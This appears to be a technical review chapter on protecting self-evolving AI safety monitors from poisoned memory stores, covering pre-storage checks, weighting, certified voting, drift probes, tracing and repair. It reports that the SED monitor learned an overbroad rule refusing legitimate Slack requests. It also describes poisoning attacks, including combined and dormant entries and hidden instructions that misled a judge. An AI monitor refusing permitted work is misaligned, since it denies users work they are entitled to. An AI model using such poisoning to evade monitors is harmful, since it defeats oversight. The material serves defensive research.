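A self-evolving monitor can apply a new rule to the next request, so the best time to catch a bad rule is before it enters the store. Other defences work later, when the monitor retrieves entries or when the language model reads them. Some add several seconds to every verdict, and others keep out useful entries along with the bad ones.

### Testing a rule before the monitor uses it

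SED had learned from one attack to refuse legitimate requests to add people to Slack channels. Noor and Jiang built a broadness check that runs after the synthesiser proposes a rule and before SED saves it.

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule covers. In the Slack test, these included adding one person, adding several at once, and inviting people from inside and outside the organisation. The model works only from the proposed rule and the attack, and never sees the tasks used for evaluation.
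2. The check looks for two signs that the rule is too broad. Ordinary code tests whether the rule covers actions such as adding, inviting or granting access without an exception for requests from the user. A language model also judges whether the rule would block the eight requests. Either sign is enough.
3. If the rule is too broad, the synthesiser rewrites it to exempt the user's own requests while still stopping the attack. The check then tests the new version. It allows at most two rewrites.
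4. SED accepts a rewritten rule if it still detects the attack and is no longer too broad. If no version meets both conditions, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and logs the case.

A simpler fix, borrowed from Membrane, is to give the synthesiser a matched harmless example along with the harmful run. The table compares the two fixes on legitimate tasks.

| Store | Nemotron: tasks completed | Nemotron: runs with a refusal | gpt-oss-120b: tasks completed |
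|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| Poisoned, matched harmless example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| Poisoned, broadness check | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The original injection still failed in all 60 attempts under each condition, so neither fix weakened the defence against it. The results don't show which fix is better, because the difference on Nemotron is only three runs out of 50 and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The broadness check's lead on Nemotron came entirely from one task, adding several people at once, which the agent completed in eight of ten runs with the check and three of ten with the matched example. On the other four tasks, the matched example was slightly ahead (38 of 40 runs, against 36). The eight generated requests included bulk additions, whereas the single matched example probably taught the synthesiser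 little about cases unlike itself.

The check narrowed nine of the ten overly broad rules and failed on one. Five of the ten runs still contained a refusal, so in at least four of them the agent refused a legitimate request even though every rule had passed. A check on a rule's wording can't prevent such refusals. Noor and Jiang suggest that future checks also test how a rule changes the agent's behaviour before the system stores it permanently.

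The check may also do worse on problems its designers have not seen. Its main test is code that looks for rules about adding, inviting and granting access, which is where SED had gone wrong. An operator worried about rules on payments would have to write a different test. But the generated requests improve on the sample of normal traffic that worm filters used, because they concentrate on what the new rule is likely to block.

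### How much does Membrane gain from pairing?

Membrane builds the harmless example into its normal learning process. Choi and colleagues removed its components one at a time to see what each contributed. The figures are percentages, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Component removed | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusal | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusal |
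|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 6.3 |
| Written conditions for blocking and permitting | 10.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Learning from harmful and harmless requests in pairs | 12.3 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| Description of the tool action | – | – | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| Relevance filter | 12.7 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 8.8 |

Learning in pairs matters most. Without it, false refusals more than quadrupled on both benchmarks and more attacks succeeded. On AgentHarm, removing the written conditions or the tool description led the guard to stop more attacks but refuse far more harmless tasks.

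The harmless example seems to matter more than the format of the entry. When Choi and colleagues instead added components one at a time, one step gave the entries fields for what to block and what to permit but supplied no harmless requests to learn from. False refusals stayed high at that step (12.2% on HarmBench and 29.3% on AgentHarm) and fell only when the harmless counterparts were added. An operator who adds a "when to allow this" field to every entry but has only attacks to fill it from can therefore expect little improvement. A monitor learning from live traffic has much the same problem, because Membrane can't yet produce suitable counterparts by itself.

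### Entries that pass one at a time

A check on each new entry can catch only harm that is visible in that entry. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks miss in task agents. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases in which an attacker plants false material in an agent's memory. In some cases, a single record is plainly bad. In others, the attacker spreads the material over several plausible records, which do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. The rest use a dormant record, which has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing a month-end report.

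The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single bad record | Several records combined | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language-model judge before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
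| Several defences together | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single record, but only 56% of those that combined records and 64% of those that used a dormant record. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a structural blind spot in any filter that acts before storage.

Their explanation is convincing for combined records. They tested it by removing records from what the agent had retrieved and measuring how much the response changed. For two records, A and B:

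Interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

Suppose the agent misbehaves only when it has both records. Removing either one, or both, stops the misbehaviour, so all three effects equal 1 and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record independently contributed half of the effect, the interaction would be ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. The measured average interaction for combined records was 0.176, so the harm depended partly on the combination, which a filter that checks one record at a time cannot detect.

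The explanation is less convincing for dormant records. The language-model judge prevented 75% of those attacks, about the same as for single bad records (73%). The instruction in a dormant record can be explicit, and a judge may flag it without any information about when it will take effect.

Gao and colleagues did not test monitors, but a monitor's store could have the same problem. If someone adds many accurate entries on one sensitive subject, all labelled safe, each will pass an accuracy check. The broadness check also examines one rule at a time, so it could pass several narrow rules that together block most of an employee's work.

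### Ranking unvetted entries lower

Membrane can also limit the damage after a bad entry has entered the store. It ranks each entry by multiplying its similarity to the request by a weight:

Score = weight × (1 + cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the part after the weight runs from 0 to 1. Entries normally have a weight of 1. In the poisoning test, Choi and colleagues gave a weight of 0.1 to the entries that had bypassed the learning process. At the 20% dose, false refusals fell from 32.1% to 10.8%, the same rate as with a clean store. At the 10% dose, they fell from 22.1% to 10.0%. Membrane no longer retrieved any of the bad entries.

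The effect was so complete because of how the formula scores entries. With a weight of 0.1, an unvetted entry that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1. A trusted entry with a cosine similarity of zero, which usually means the texts are unrelated, scores 0.5. The unvetted entry therefore ranks below even irrelevant trusted ones, and Membrane will not retrieve it if there are enough trusted entries to fill the list. Even a weight of 0.5 would rank a perfect unvetted match below every trusted entry with a positive similarity.

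Banning unvetted entries also delays useful ones. If another company shares 50 good examples of a jailbreak that appeared this morning, they will have no effect until someone approves them.

The ban also depends on knowing which entries are unvetted. The test supplied this information, so it shows what Membrane can do with accurate provenance but not whether it can find bad entries. An insider who can edit an entry's weight could set it to 1. Every entry added through the normal learning process automatically gets a weight of 1, so the weighting doesn't protect against poisoned feedback or a judge's false alarms. SED wrote its overbroad Slack rule in the normal way, so the rule would have had full weight under this scheme.

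### What does the relevance filter add?

Membrane's critic drops retrieved entries that do not apply to the request. In the removal test above, the critic cut attack success by 3.6 percentage points on HarmBench and 3.0 on AgentHarm. When Choi and colleagues instead built the system up and added the critic last, attack success on AgentHarm fell by only 0.6 points and false refusals rose by 0.8. They ran that test on a later version of Membrane that lacked two optional components for agents, which may explain part of the difference, but the critic's benefit for agents is still uncertain.

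Adding the critic raised the average time per request from 2.3 to 12.9 seconds on HarmBench and from 2.4 to 14.6 seconds on AgentHarm. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the critic would still need a second call to a language model, and it writes most of the system's text. A 15-second wait might be acceptable before an agent starts an hour of work, but not before every reply in a chat.

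The filter gives only partial protection against poisoning, since it removed fewer than half of the bad entries that Membrane retrieved. It is also designed to discard entries cautiously. If the critic finds that some candidates may apply but none clearly does, the guard receives the five most similar ones with the critic's verdicts attached. A bad entry is therefore more likely to reach the guard when the request is of an unfamiliar kind.

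### Does disagreement reveal a bad entry?

Another approach is to look for entries that conflict with the rest. A-MemGuard, a defence for agents' memories, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats any that disagrees with the others as suspect. This works if most of the relevant entries are good. But in *PoisonedRAG*, 96% of the texts retrieved for the targeted questions were bad, so a consensus check would have discarded the correct text.

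Conflict between examples is also normal in a monitor's store. Class-RAG deliberately retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples for every request, and entries on either side of a fine distinction should conflict. The spam filter ECUE's designers avoided deleting emails over such conflicts.

Such checks can discard a lot of good material even in question answering, where correct sources should mostly agree. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter that uses a language model to find contradictions among retrieved texts, then keeps the largest set of texts that don't contradict each other. It removed 42% of the clean texts on average and took more than seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

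### How many bad entries can a vote survive?

Some methods come with a proof that a limited number of bad entries cannot change the outcome. The simplest applies to a monitor that takes a plain vote among the nearest entries. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that the winning label stays the same if the attacker adds, changes or removes at most this many entries:

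*e* = ⌈(*a* − *b* + *t*) / 2⌉ − 1

Here *a* is the number of votes for the winning label, *b* is the number for the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if the winning label would also win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding up. The formula works because each bad entry can at worst take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes.

| Entries retrieved | Vote | Bad entries the verdict is certain to survive |
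|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 9 to 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 11 to 0 | 5 |

In the earlier example, a fourth bad entry reversed a nine-to-two vote. A vote between two labels needs at least 2*e* + 1 entries to withstand *e* bad ones, even if the entries would otherwise all agree. A monitor that retrieves three entries, as Workerville's judges do, is therefore never guaranteed to withstand more than one bad entry.

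Jia and colleagues tested the method on images and reported useful guarantees against as many as 1,000 poisoned examples. That requires a lead of about 2,000 votes, far more than a store of a few hundred entries could supply. They also proved a stronger guarantee for a version that counts every example within a fixed distance. An attacker may have enough bad entries to change either of two verdicts but not both, so analysing the cases together guarantees more correct verdicts than analysing each alone. For 1,000 poisoned examples of handwritten digits, the joint analysis raised guaranteed accuracy by 15.1%.

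The proof assumes a limit on how many entries in the whole store the attacker has tampered with, although only those near the case affect the verdict. It guarantees that the verdict stays the same, but that verdict may have been wrong to begin with. More importantly for most monitors, the proof doesn't cover a language model that reads all the entries together, because one persuasive entry can then outweigh several others.

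### Reading each entry separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the counting argument to a language model. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each retrieved text and then combines the answers, so a bad text can affect only one of the answers being combined.

RobustRAG takes a majority vote when choosing among fixed options. Suppose it retrieves ten texts and the operator wants protection against one bad text. A bad text can push out the lowest-ranked clean one, so the proof counts only the votes from the top nine. If those votes split six to three, one bad text can narrow the lead from three to two but cannot change the result, whatever it contains. In general, the lead must be greater than the number of bad texts retrieved.

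Llama 2 correctly answered 79% of multiple-choice questions about current events when given ten ordinary texts, and 78% when RobustRAG was added. RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69% of the questions, even if an attacker who knew the whole system had written one of the ten texts. The guarantee was much weaker when the model had to write its own short answer, because the system then had to combine differently worded responses. With Mistral-7B, 71% of the answers were correct without an attack, but only 38% were guaranteed to be correct. No answers were guaranteed when five of the ten texts could be poisoned.

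RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It makes ten calls instead of one, but each call processes only one text.

A monitor's verdict resembles a multiple-choice answer, so the stronger results are the more relevant ones. But separating the entries would remove the comparison that many monitors rely on. Class-RAG's classifier learned to judge a request from safe and unsafe examples together. Given only one example, it might just repeat that example's label, which would make the system little better than a plain vote. Membrane's entries should work better alone, since each one covers both what to block and what to permit. Monitors would also need more than the three or four relevant entries that many of them retrieve. Xiang and colleagues tested only question answering and short biography writing, so these claims about monitors are predictions.

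*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster method that combines texts before the model answers. It forms every possible group of *n* texts from the *K* retrieved, represents each group as a point, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. It then uses a weighted average of the embeddings in the group at the centre. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no bad text.

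In the main experiments, the method retrieved eight texts and formed groups of three, which makes 56 groups. One bad text leaves 35 groups clean, which is more than half, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers just one bad text in eight. Tan and colleagues say 20% of the texts in their tests were bad. That would be 1.6 out of eight, so the tests meet the condition only if this number was rounded down to one. Retrieving 12 texts would allow for two bad ones.

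The guarantee also covers less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far the averaged embedding can move but doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same. The reported limits under attack average between 0.84 and 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart usually come from unrelated texts, so the meaning could change completely within many of these limits.

PRA-RAG would probably be a poor fit for monitors because the most harmful entries may look almost like good ones. Class-RAG's two surgeon entries, for example, are nearly identical apart from their labels, so a method that compared only the descriptions could not identify the wrong label. The proof that PRA-RAG chooses a clean group also assumes that good and bad texts have separable embeddings, although Tan and colleagues say elsewhere that they don't assume strict separability.

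In tests, PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question and RobustRAG about 26. But PRA-RAG made some models less accurate. When no texts were poisoned, Vicuna-7B correctly answered 67% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with ordinary retrieval and 53% with PRA-RAG.

None of these guarantees would cover the original *PoisonedRAG* attack, which filled nearly all of the retrieved set. The guarantees are most useful for common kinds of request, where the store holds many good entries and an attacker can add only a few.

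### What is lost by learning less?

Stopping the monitor from learning is the surest protection against poisoning, but it leaves the monitor less able to deal with new attacks. In Choi and colleagues' tests on live traffic, a monitor with a frozen store of examples let through about twice as many attacks as one whose store kept growing (23.5% against 12.7% on HarmBench, and 43.6% against 20.0% on AgentHarm).

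Human review of each entry causes a similar but shorter delay. If approval takes a day and 500 attempts using a new jailbreak arrive in that time, waiting could let through up to about 120 more attacks at the AgentHarm rates. The real number would be lower, because a monitor without review also needs time to learn. But the monitor with the growing store refused about twice as many harmless tasks on AgentHarm, so an operator with few attackers might reasonably prefer the delay.

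A filter can also do serious damage by rejecting a good entry. Losing SED's much-used "Developer Mode" rule would matter far more than losing a rule that SED never retrieves again, so the share of good entries that a filter rejects is a poor measure of this damage.

An operator could also retrain the monitor instead of keeping a store. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Membrane's guard on the same interactions used to build the store. The fine-tuned guard let through only 0.9% of attacks that used an unfamiliar jailbreak, but it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for Membrane with a growing store. The difference was even larger on harmless prompts from outside sources.

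| Monitor | False refusal, XSTest | False refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with no store | 16.0% | 56.9% |
| Membrane, frozen store | 9.1% | 33.5% |
| Guard fine-tuned on five kinds of jailbreak | 52.5% | 94.1% |

Fine-tuning on a small set of attacks evidently made the guard flag nearly everything. A larger and more varied training set might avoid much of this problem, but it would take longer to collect. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the risk of poisoning either, since an attacker can corrupt the training data.

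### Which gains deserve less trust?

Many papers on filters for poisoned retrieval report near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym argue that the tests often make the poisoned texts easy to spot. The released code for *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poisoned texts that contained the question, and another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. For six, they could not tell from the published material.

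They measured how much this matters by removing only the question from the original bad texts. The system still retrieved 93% of the texts for their targets, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

AUROC, the usual measure of detection, can hide such a failure. It is the chance that a filter scores a random bad text as more suspicious than a random clean one. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter on bad medical texts that they had padded to a normal length. Its AUROC was still 0.953, so it ranked the texts fairly well, but the threshold it used was badly placed and missed 98.6% of the bad texts. A threshold set to remove 5% of clean texts would have missed 32.1%.

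Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers can't tell how much clean text those filters discard. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, the first stage of TrustRAG, a well-known filter, removed 24% of clean texts. Another filter, DRS, removed 10%, although its threshold was meant to remove 1%.

These findings justify caution, but they do not provide a correction to apply to each paper. Kumar and Sahaym used only four collections of text, and their measure of test easiness pointed in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. They studied only question-answering systems, not safety monitors.

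Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% to roughly 10%. That figure warrants some caution because, according to Kumar and Sahaym, the bad texts in the evaluation repeated the same passage five to ten times. The criticism doesn't affect RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy, because the proof covers a bad text with any content. PRA-RAG's reported attack success rates of around 1% warrant more caution, since its guarantee does not extend to the answers. Gao and colleagues show that their filters barely affected the agents' ordinary work, but this result doesn't show how many useful new records the filters would reject.

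Both studies of safety systems avoid the most common fault by reporting false refusals as well as attack success. In Membrane's weighting test, however, the provenance record marked every bad entry, so they were easy to identify. In a similar test by Kumar and Sahaym, the source identified the bad texts perfectly, and they did not count this as detection. The broadness check also had help from code aimed at the one mistake that SED was known to make. The evidence for learning with harmless counterparts is stronger. This method reduced both kinds of error on both of Membrane's benchmarks, and a single harmless example also helped SED, which has a different design.

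## How can an operator notice a shift and undo it?

Checks before storage let some bad entries through, and a monitor may never delete them on its own, as SED's overbroad rule showed. So the operator needs a way to notice that the monitor's verdicts have shifted, find the entries responsible and repair the store.

### A fixed set of probes

An operator can test a monitor with probes, a fixed set of cases that people have labelled safe or unsafe. After each batch of new entries, the operator runs the monitor on every probe with both the old and new versions of the store and compares the two verdicts. Like a regression test in software, this checks whether the monitor still behaves as it did before the update.

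The operator must keep probes out of the store. If a probe got in, the monitor would retrieve its label and probably judge that case correctly, however badly it judged similar ones. A self-evolving monitor should therefore stop learning while the test runs. The operator should also run the old version twice, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same borderline case. If two runs of the old version differ on four of 300 probes, four differences between the old and new versions are weak evidence of a shift.

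An operator who compares only totals can miss a shift. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without several defences against poisoned retrieval. In one test, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses both without a defence and with the TrustRAG filter, but with the filter it had disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the apparent improvements but only 6 of the apparent failures. In the other 14, the model mentioned the attacker's answer only to question or reject it. A monitor's verdicts are easier to score than these responses, but people should still read the cases where the verdict changed, because a probe's label may be wrong.

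### Has the monitor changed, or the traffic?

The block rate, the share of all requests that the monitor refuses, can't show on its own whether the monitor has shifted, though many operators will watch it. If it rises from 4% in March to 7% in April, the monitor may have become stricter, or users may have sent more harmful requests. The rate can also stay steady while the monitor changes, because a fall in attacks can offset a rise in false refusals.

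An operator can use a saved copy of the monitor to tell whether the monitor or the requests changed. The operator saves the March example store with its embedding model, language model and prompt, then runs the saved and current versions on requests from both March and the later month.

| | March requests | April requests |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 4% blocked | 6% blocked |
| April version | 4.5% blocked | 7% blocked |

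The change in traffic alone raises the rate by two percentage points with the March version of the store. The change in the store adds one more point on the April requests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar method when they tested saved copies of an assistant's memory on the same 40 requests.

People have to label the disagreements, because the frozen copy doesn't show which version is right. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 April requests, with 125 newly blocked and 25 newly allowed, reviewers only have to read those 150. They will miss any request that both versions get wrong, which is one reason to keep labelled probes as well.

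### What six changes mean, and what none means

Suppose six of 300 probes change, all from "allow" to "block". The sign test calculates how likely such a one-sided result would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. The chance that all six go towards blocking is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Six changes towards allowing would have been just as striking, so the test doubles the figure:

*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

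This is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five changes in one direction would give 0.063, which is not.

The calculation assumes that the six changes are independent. If the six probes are rewordings of one request and the same new rule changed the responses to all of them, they count as a single change, and the *p*-value is 1. The sign test also detects only a net shift in one direction. It would not detect TrustRAG's 20 changes in each direction, although 40% of the responses had changed.

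A test with no changes is informative too. If the true change rate is *r*, the chance that 300 randomly drawn probes show no change is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of verdicts have changed. This holds only if the probes are a random sample of the traffic, not a hand-picked set of difficult cases. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% change would still mean 100 changed verdicts daily.

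### How a narrow shift escapes

Suppose legitimate requests to add people to channels make up 0.5% of traffic, and a rule like SED's makes the monitor refuse 64% of them. Only 0.32% of all verdicts would change. A random sample of 300 probes would include one or two such requests on average, and about 38% of samples would show no change. Fewer than one sample in 1,000 would show the six changes that the sign test needs. Yet at 10,000 requests a day, the monitor would wrongly refuse 32 of them.

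The remedy is to divide the probes into groups by type of action and test each group separately. A group of 30 requests to add people would show about 19 changes.

Finding no changes is less reassuring when a group is small. If none of 30 probes change, the upper bound is still 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% in each of ten groups would take about 3,000 probes in total. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. A simple correction for ten groups is to divide the 0.05 threshold by ten. A group then needs nine changes in one direction (*p* = 0.004) instead of six. The rule about adding people would still fail easily.

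The groups should include rare but serious harms, even if nobody has requested them recently. To estimate the change across all traffic, the operator can weight each group's result by its share of requests.

### Tracing a verdict to its entries

When a probe or a complaint exposes a wrong verdict, the operator has to find the entries that caused it. This is much easier if the system logs the entries it retrieved for each verdict, along with their versions and order. Otherwise the operator has to repeat the search, which may return different entries if the store has changed since.

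The most direct test is to remove an entry and rerun the case. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automated this for task agents. For each retrieved entry, their system calculates:

Influence = harm with the entry − harm without it

It combines this with a second score for entries that contradict similar ones, then deletes the entries with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary conversation, with 15% to 20% of the memory poisoned. On GPT-4o, attack success fell from 70% to zero in question answering and from 83.3% to zero in a second kind of task. When the same number of entries were deleted at random, the attack success rates were 74% and 87.3%. The second score would suit monitors less well, because their stores often contain entries that conflict for good reason.

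Removing one entry at a time can fail when several bad entries support each other. Suppose entries A and B both label invoice fraud safe, and either is enough to mislead the monitor. Removing only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing both would correct the verdict. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but it is manageable in a monitor that retrieves few entries. Class-RAG retrieves four, so an operator could test removing each of the 15 possible combinations.

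The result of removing an entry also depends on whether another entry replaces it. MemAudit searches again after each removal, so a newly retrieved entry may cause the change in the result. Dahal and Xiong did not replace the removed entry, which isolates the effect of its text but does not show how the repaired system would behave.

Published methods can trace poisoned texts in question answering with high accuracy. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a reported wrong answer. A language model judges whether each of the five texts most similar to the question encourages that answer. The system removes those that do and retrieves more until five pass. Its judgments were 97.4% to 99.6% accurate against three attacks.

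*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces its successor, RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin scores each candidate text on its similarity to the question, its relevance and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It then divides the texts into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring one as poisoned. The table compares the two methods on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using five attacks meant to produce a false answer and four meant to make the system refuse.

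| Aim of the attack | Method | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts flagged | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | RAGForensics | 0–1% | 2–6% | 0–1% |
| False answer | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0–1% |
| Refusal | RAGForensics | 54–87% | 0–4% | 56–93% |
| Refusal | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |

RAGForensics failed on the second group because, according to the RAGOrigin paper, instructions hidden in the poisoned texts misled the model that examined them. This is a concern for monitors, because poisoned monitors have mostly failed by blocking too much. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per incident.

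These accuracy figures probably don't apply to monitors. A specific false answer, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive, is distinctive enough to search for. But every accurate entry labelled unsafe makes a verdict of "unsafe" more likely, so RAGOrigin might score those entries as highly as the bad one.

One check from RAGForensics would transfer easily to monitors. It removes the suspect texts and reruns the query, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it rules out poisoning as the cause. A monitor that repeats its mistake without the suspect entries may have a fault in its model or prompt, which repairing the store won't fix.

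### Restoring, deleting and rebuilding

A versioned store keeps earlier versions of its entries, so the operator can return to a known state. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot before an update and, after restoring it, reopens the database to check that the contents match. Its recovery starts only when an outside detector triggers it, so the operator still needs the tests above. Backups also need separate protection, because an insider who can corrupt the store might otherwise destroy them too. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) includes such an attack in its recovery tests. Many agents have nothing to restore from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it examined.

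Restoring an old version discards every good entry added since, while deleting only the bad entry leaves whatever the system derived from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of repair on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. In each task, one to three faulty memories had already led an agent to a wrong answer, and the repair system started with those memories identified. The paper's own method follows recorded dependencies from the faulty memories, keeps anything with independent support and repeats only the steps that the corrected answer needs.

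| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Corrected and stayed correct | Harmless memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% |
| Delete everything retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 79% |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow dependencies, repeat needed steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% |
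| Follow dependencies, repeat all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. Wang and colleagues emphasise the first of those, where their method beats the others, but repeating every step gives the most lasting repair. It needed 24 model calls per task instead of 5.7, which an operator could easily accept for an occasional incident.

The experiment provides little evidence about derived entries, because the method judged that 141 of 143 still had independent support and withdrew none. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the handling of derived entries directly in *MEMOREPAIR*. When they deleted, corrected or replaced a source, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries in use. MemoRepair first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from sound material and returns only entries that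 pass validation. No affected entry stayed in use, but this follows from the design if the provenance record is complete.

Small gaps in that record can leave many affected entries in use: 17.7% when the researchers removed 1% of the links between entries, and 61.8% when they removed 5%. These figures are about what one would expect if reaching each affected entry depended on roughly 19 links, because 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17%. Rebuilding also recovers only some of the withdrawn entries. MemoRepair returned 5% to 45% of those it considered repairable, depending on the task and the kind of change.

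For a monitor, the right repair depends on the kind of entry. Suppose a reviewer finds a stored case of invoice fraud wrongly labelled "safe". Correcting the label repairs that entry. If the system also merged the case into a general rule, the operator should withdraw the rule and rewrite it from the remaining cases. If the monitor stored verdicts it had reached using the bad entry, someone has to judge those cases again. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a similar distinction for agents. The system revokes derived beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding and logs any action it cannot reverse. A monitor's past verdicts belong in such a log because the operator can't undo them, but can at least use the log to find the people the monitor wrongly refused.

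If provenance identifies a bad source, the operator can remove all its entries at once. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures on an agent's memory with 30 bad entries, and this one did best. It scored 0.64 on a scale that rewards removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Filters that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Removing entries by source would not help with a rule like SED's, which came from normal learning.

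After any repair, the operator should rerun the probes and compare the store before and after. *MemSecBench* (2026) judges repairs this way, checking that the bad memory is gone and the harmless ones remain. It does not count a deletion command, or an agent's report that it deleted something, as proof.

### Fading suspicious entries

Deletion is risky when the operator is unsure which entries are bad. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, instead reduce the influence of suspicious entries gradually. Like Membrane, their system, DREAM, multiplies each entry's similarity by a weight, but it updates the weights between tasks:

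1. It adds slight random noise to every entry's embedding.
2. It scores how close the altered embedding stays to the original, and how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the whole store.
3. It treats entries with unusually low scores as suspects.
4. It raises the weights of stable entries that have proved useful and lowers the rest, with suspects falling fastest.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on task agents against two attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. These are the results in percent with GPT-5.4-mini, first without a defence and then with DREAM.

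| Attack | Task | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Health records (eICU) | 100 → 2.1 | 70.8 → 85.0 |
| AgentPoison | Health records (MIMIC-III) | 100 → 0 | 54.6 → 62.3 |
| AgentPoison | General questions | 60.0 → 0 | 26.2 → 61.2 |
| MINJA | Health records (eICU) | 90.7 → 1.6 | 69.5 → 77.0 |
| MINJA | Health records (MIMIC-III) | 63.4 → 0 | 44.2 → 49.1 |
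| MINJA | General questions | 90.8 → 12.0 | 28.5 → 58.4 |

The gains are large, but one result suggests the method may be fragile. The stability score has three parts, two of which depend on the same similarity. Leaving out one of those two raised attack success on the eICU records from 2% to 77%, but leaving out both brought it back to 2%.

DREAM would also have trouble with a mislabelled entry in a monitor. Its embeddings represent the stored request but not the response stored with it. If a monitor used the same design, two copies of a request with opposite labels would get about the same stability score. An operator might be able to use the record of which entries have proved useful to tell them apart, but only if someone knew which verdicts had been right.

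That record could also penalise rare entries. At the base decay rate that worked best on the eICU records, an entry with no record of usefulness would lose about a third of its weight each round, even if nobody suspected it. The unused pathogen entry in the earlier example could gradually lose its weight this way. An operator could exempt such entries, and a lowered weight is at least easier to restore than a deleted entry.

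### Drift or a change of policy?

Some shifts are intentional. Suppose the operator decides to allow detailed questions about household chemicals that the monitor used to refuse. The old probes will then report errors even if the monitor is doing what the operator wants. The operator should therefore relabel the affected probes before changing the store, and record who approved the new policy and why. The operator can then treat changes that match the new labels as intended and any others as drift.

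Drift can be an improvement, and the operator may want to keep it, but that should be a deliberate decision. If staff relabel probes just because the monitor now disagrees with the existing labels, the probes can no longer detect drift.

The engineer on duty should be able to immediately stop the monitor from learning or restore the last approved version, since both steps are easy to reverse. The people responsible for the safety policy should decide whether to keep the new verdicts, because that depends on which harms and which refusals are acceptable. They should take advice from specialists on subjects such as pathogens. The model that labels the monitor's cases should not make this decision, because its mistakes may have caused the drift.

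*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that a repair must also be open to challenge, because otherwise rollback is only internal maintenance. For a monitor, that could mean letting people whose requests were refused ask for a human review. Successful appeals would also give the operator examples of harmless requests that the system should have allowed, which SED's learning process discards.
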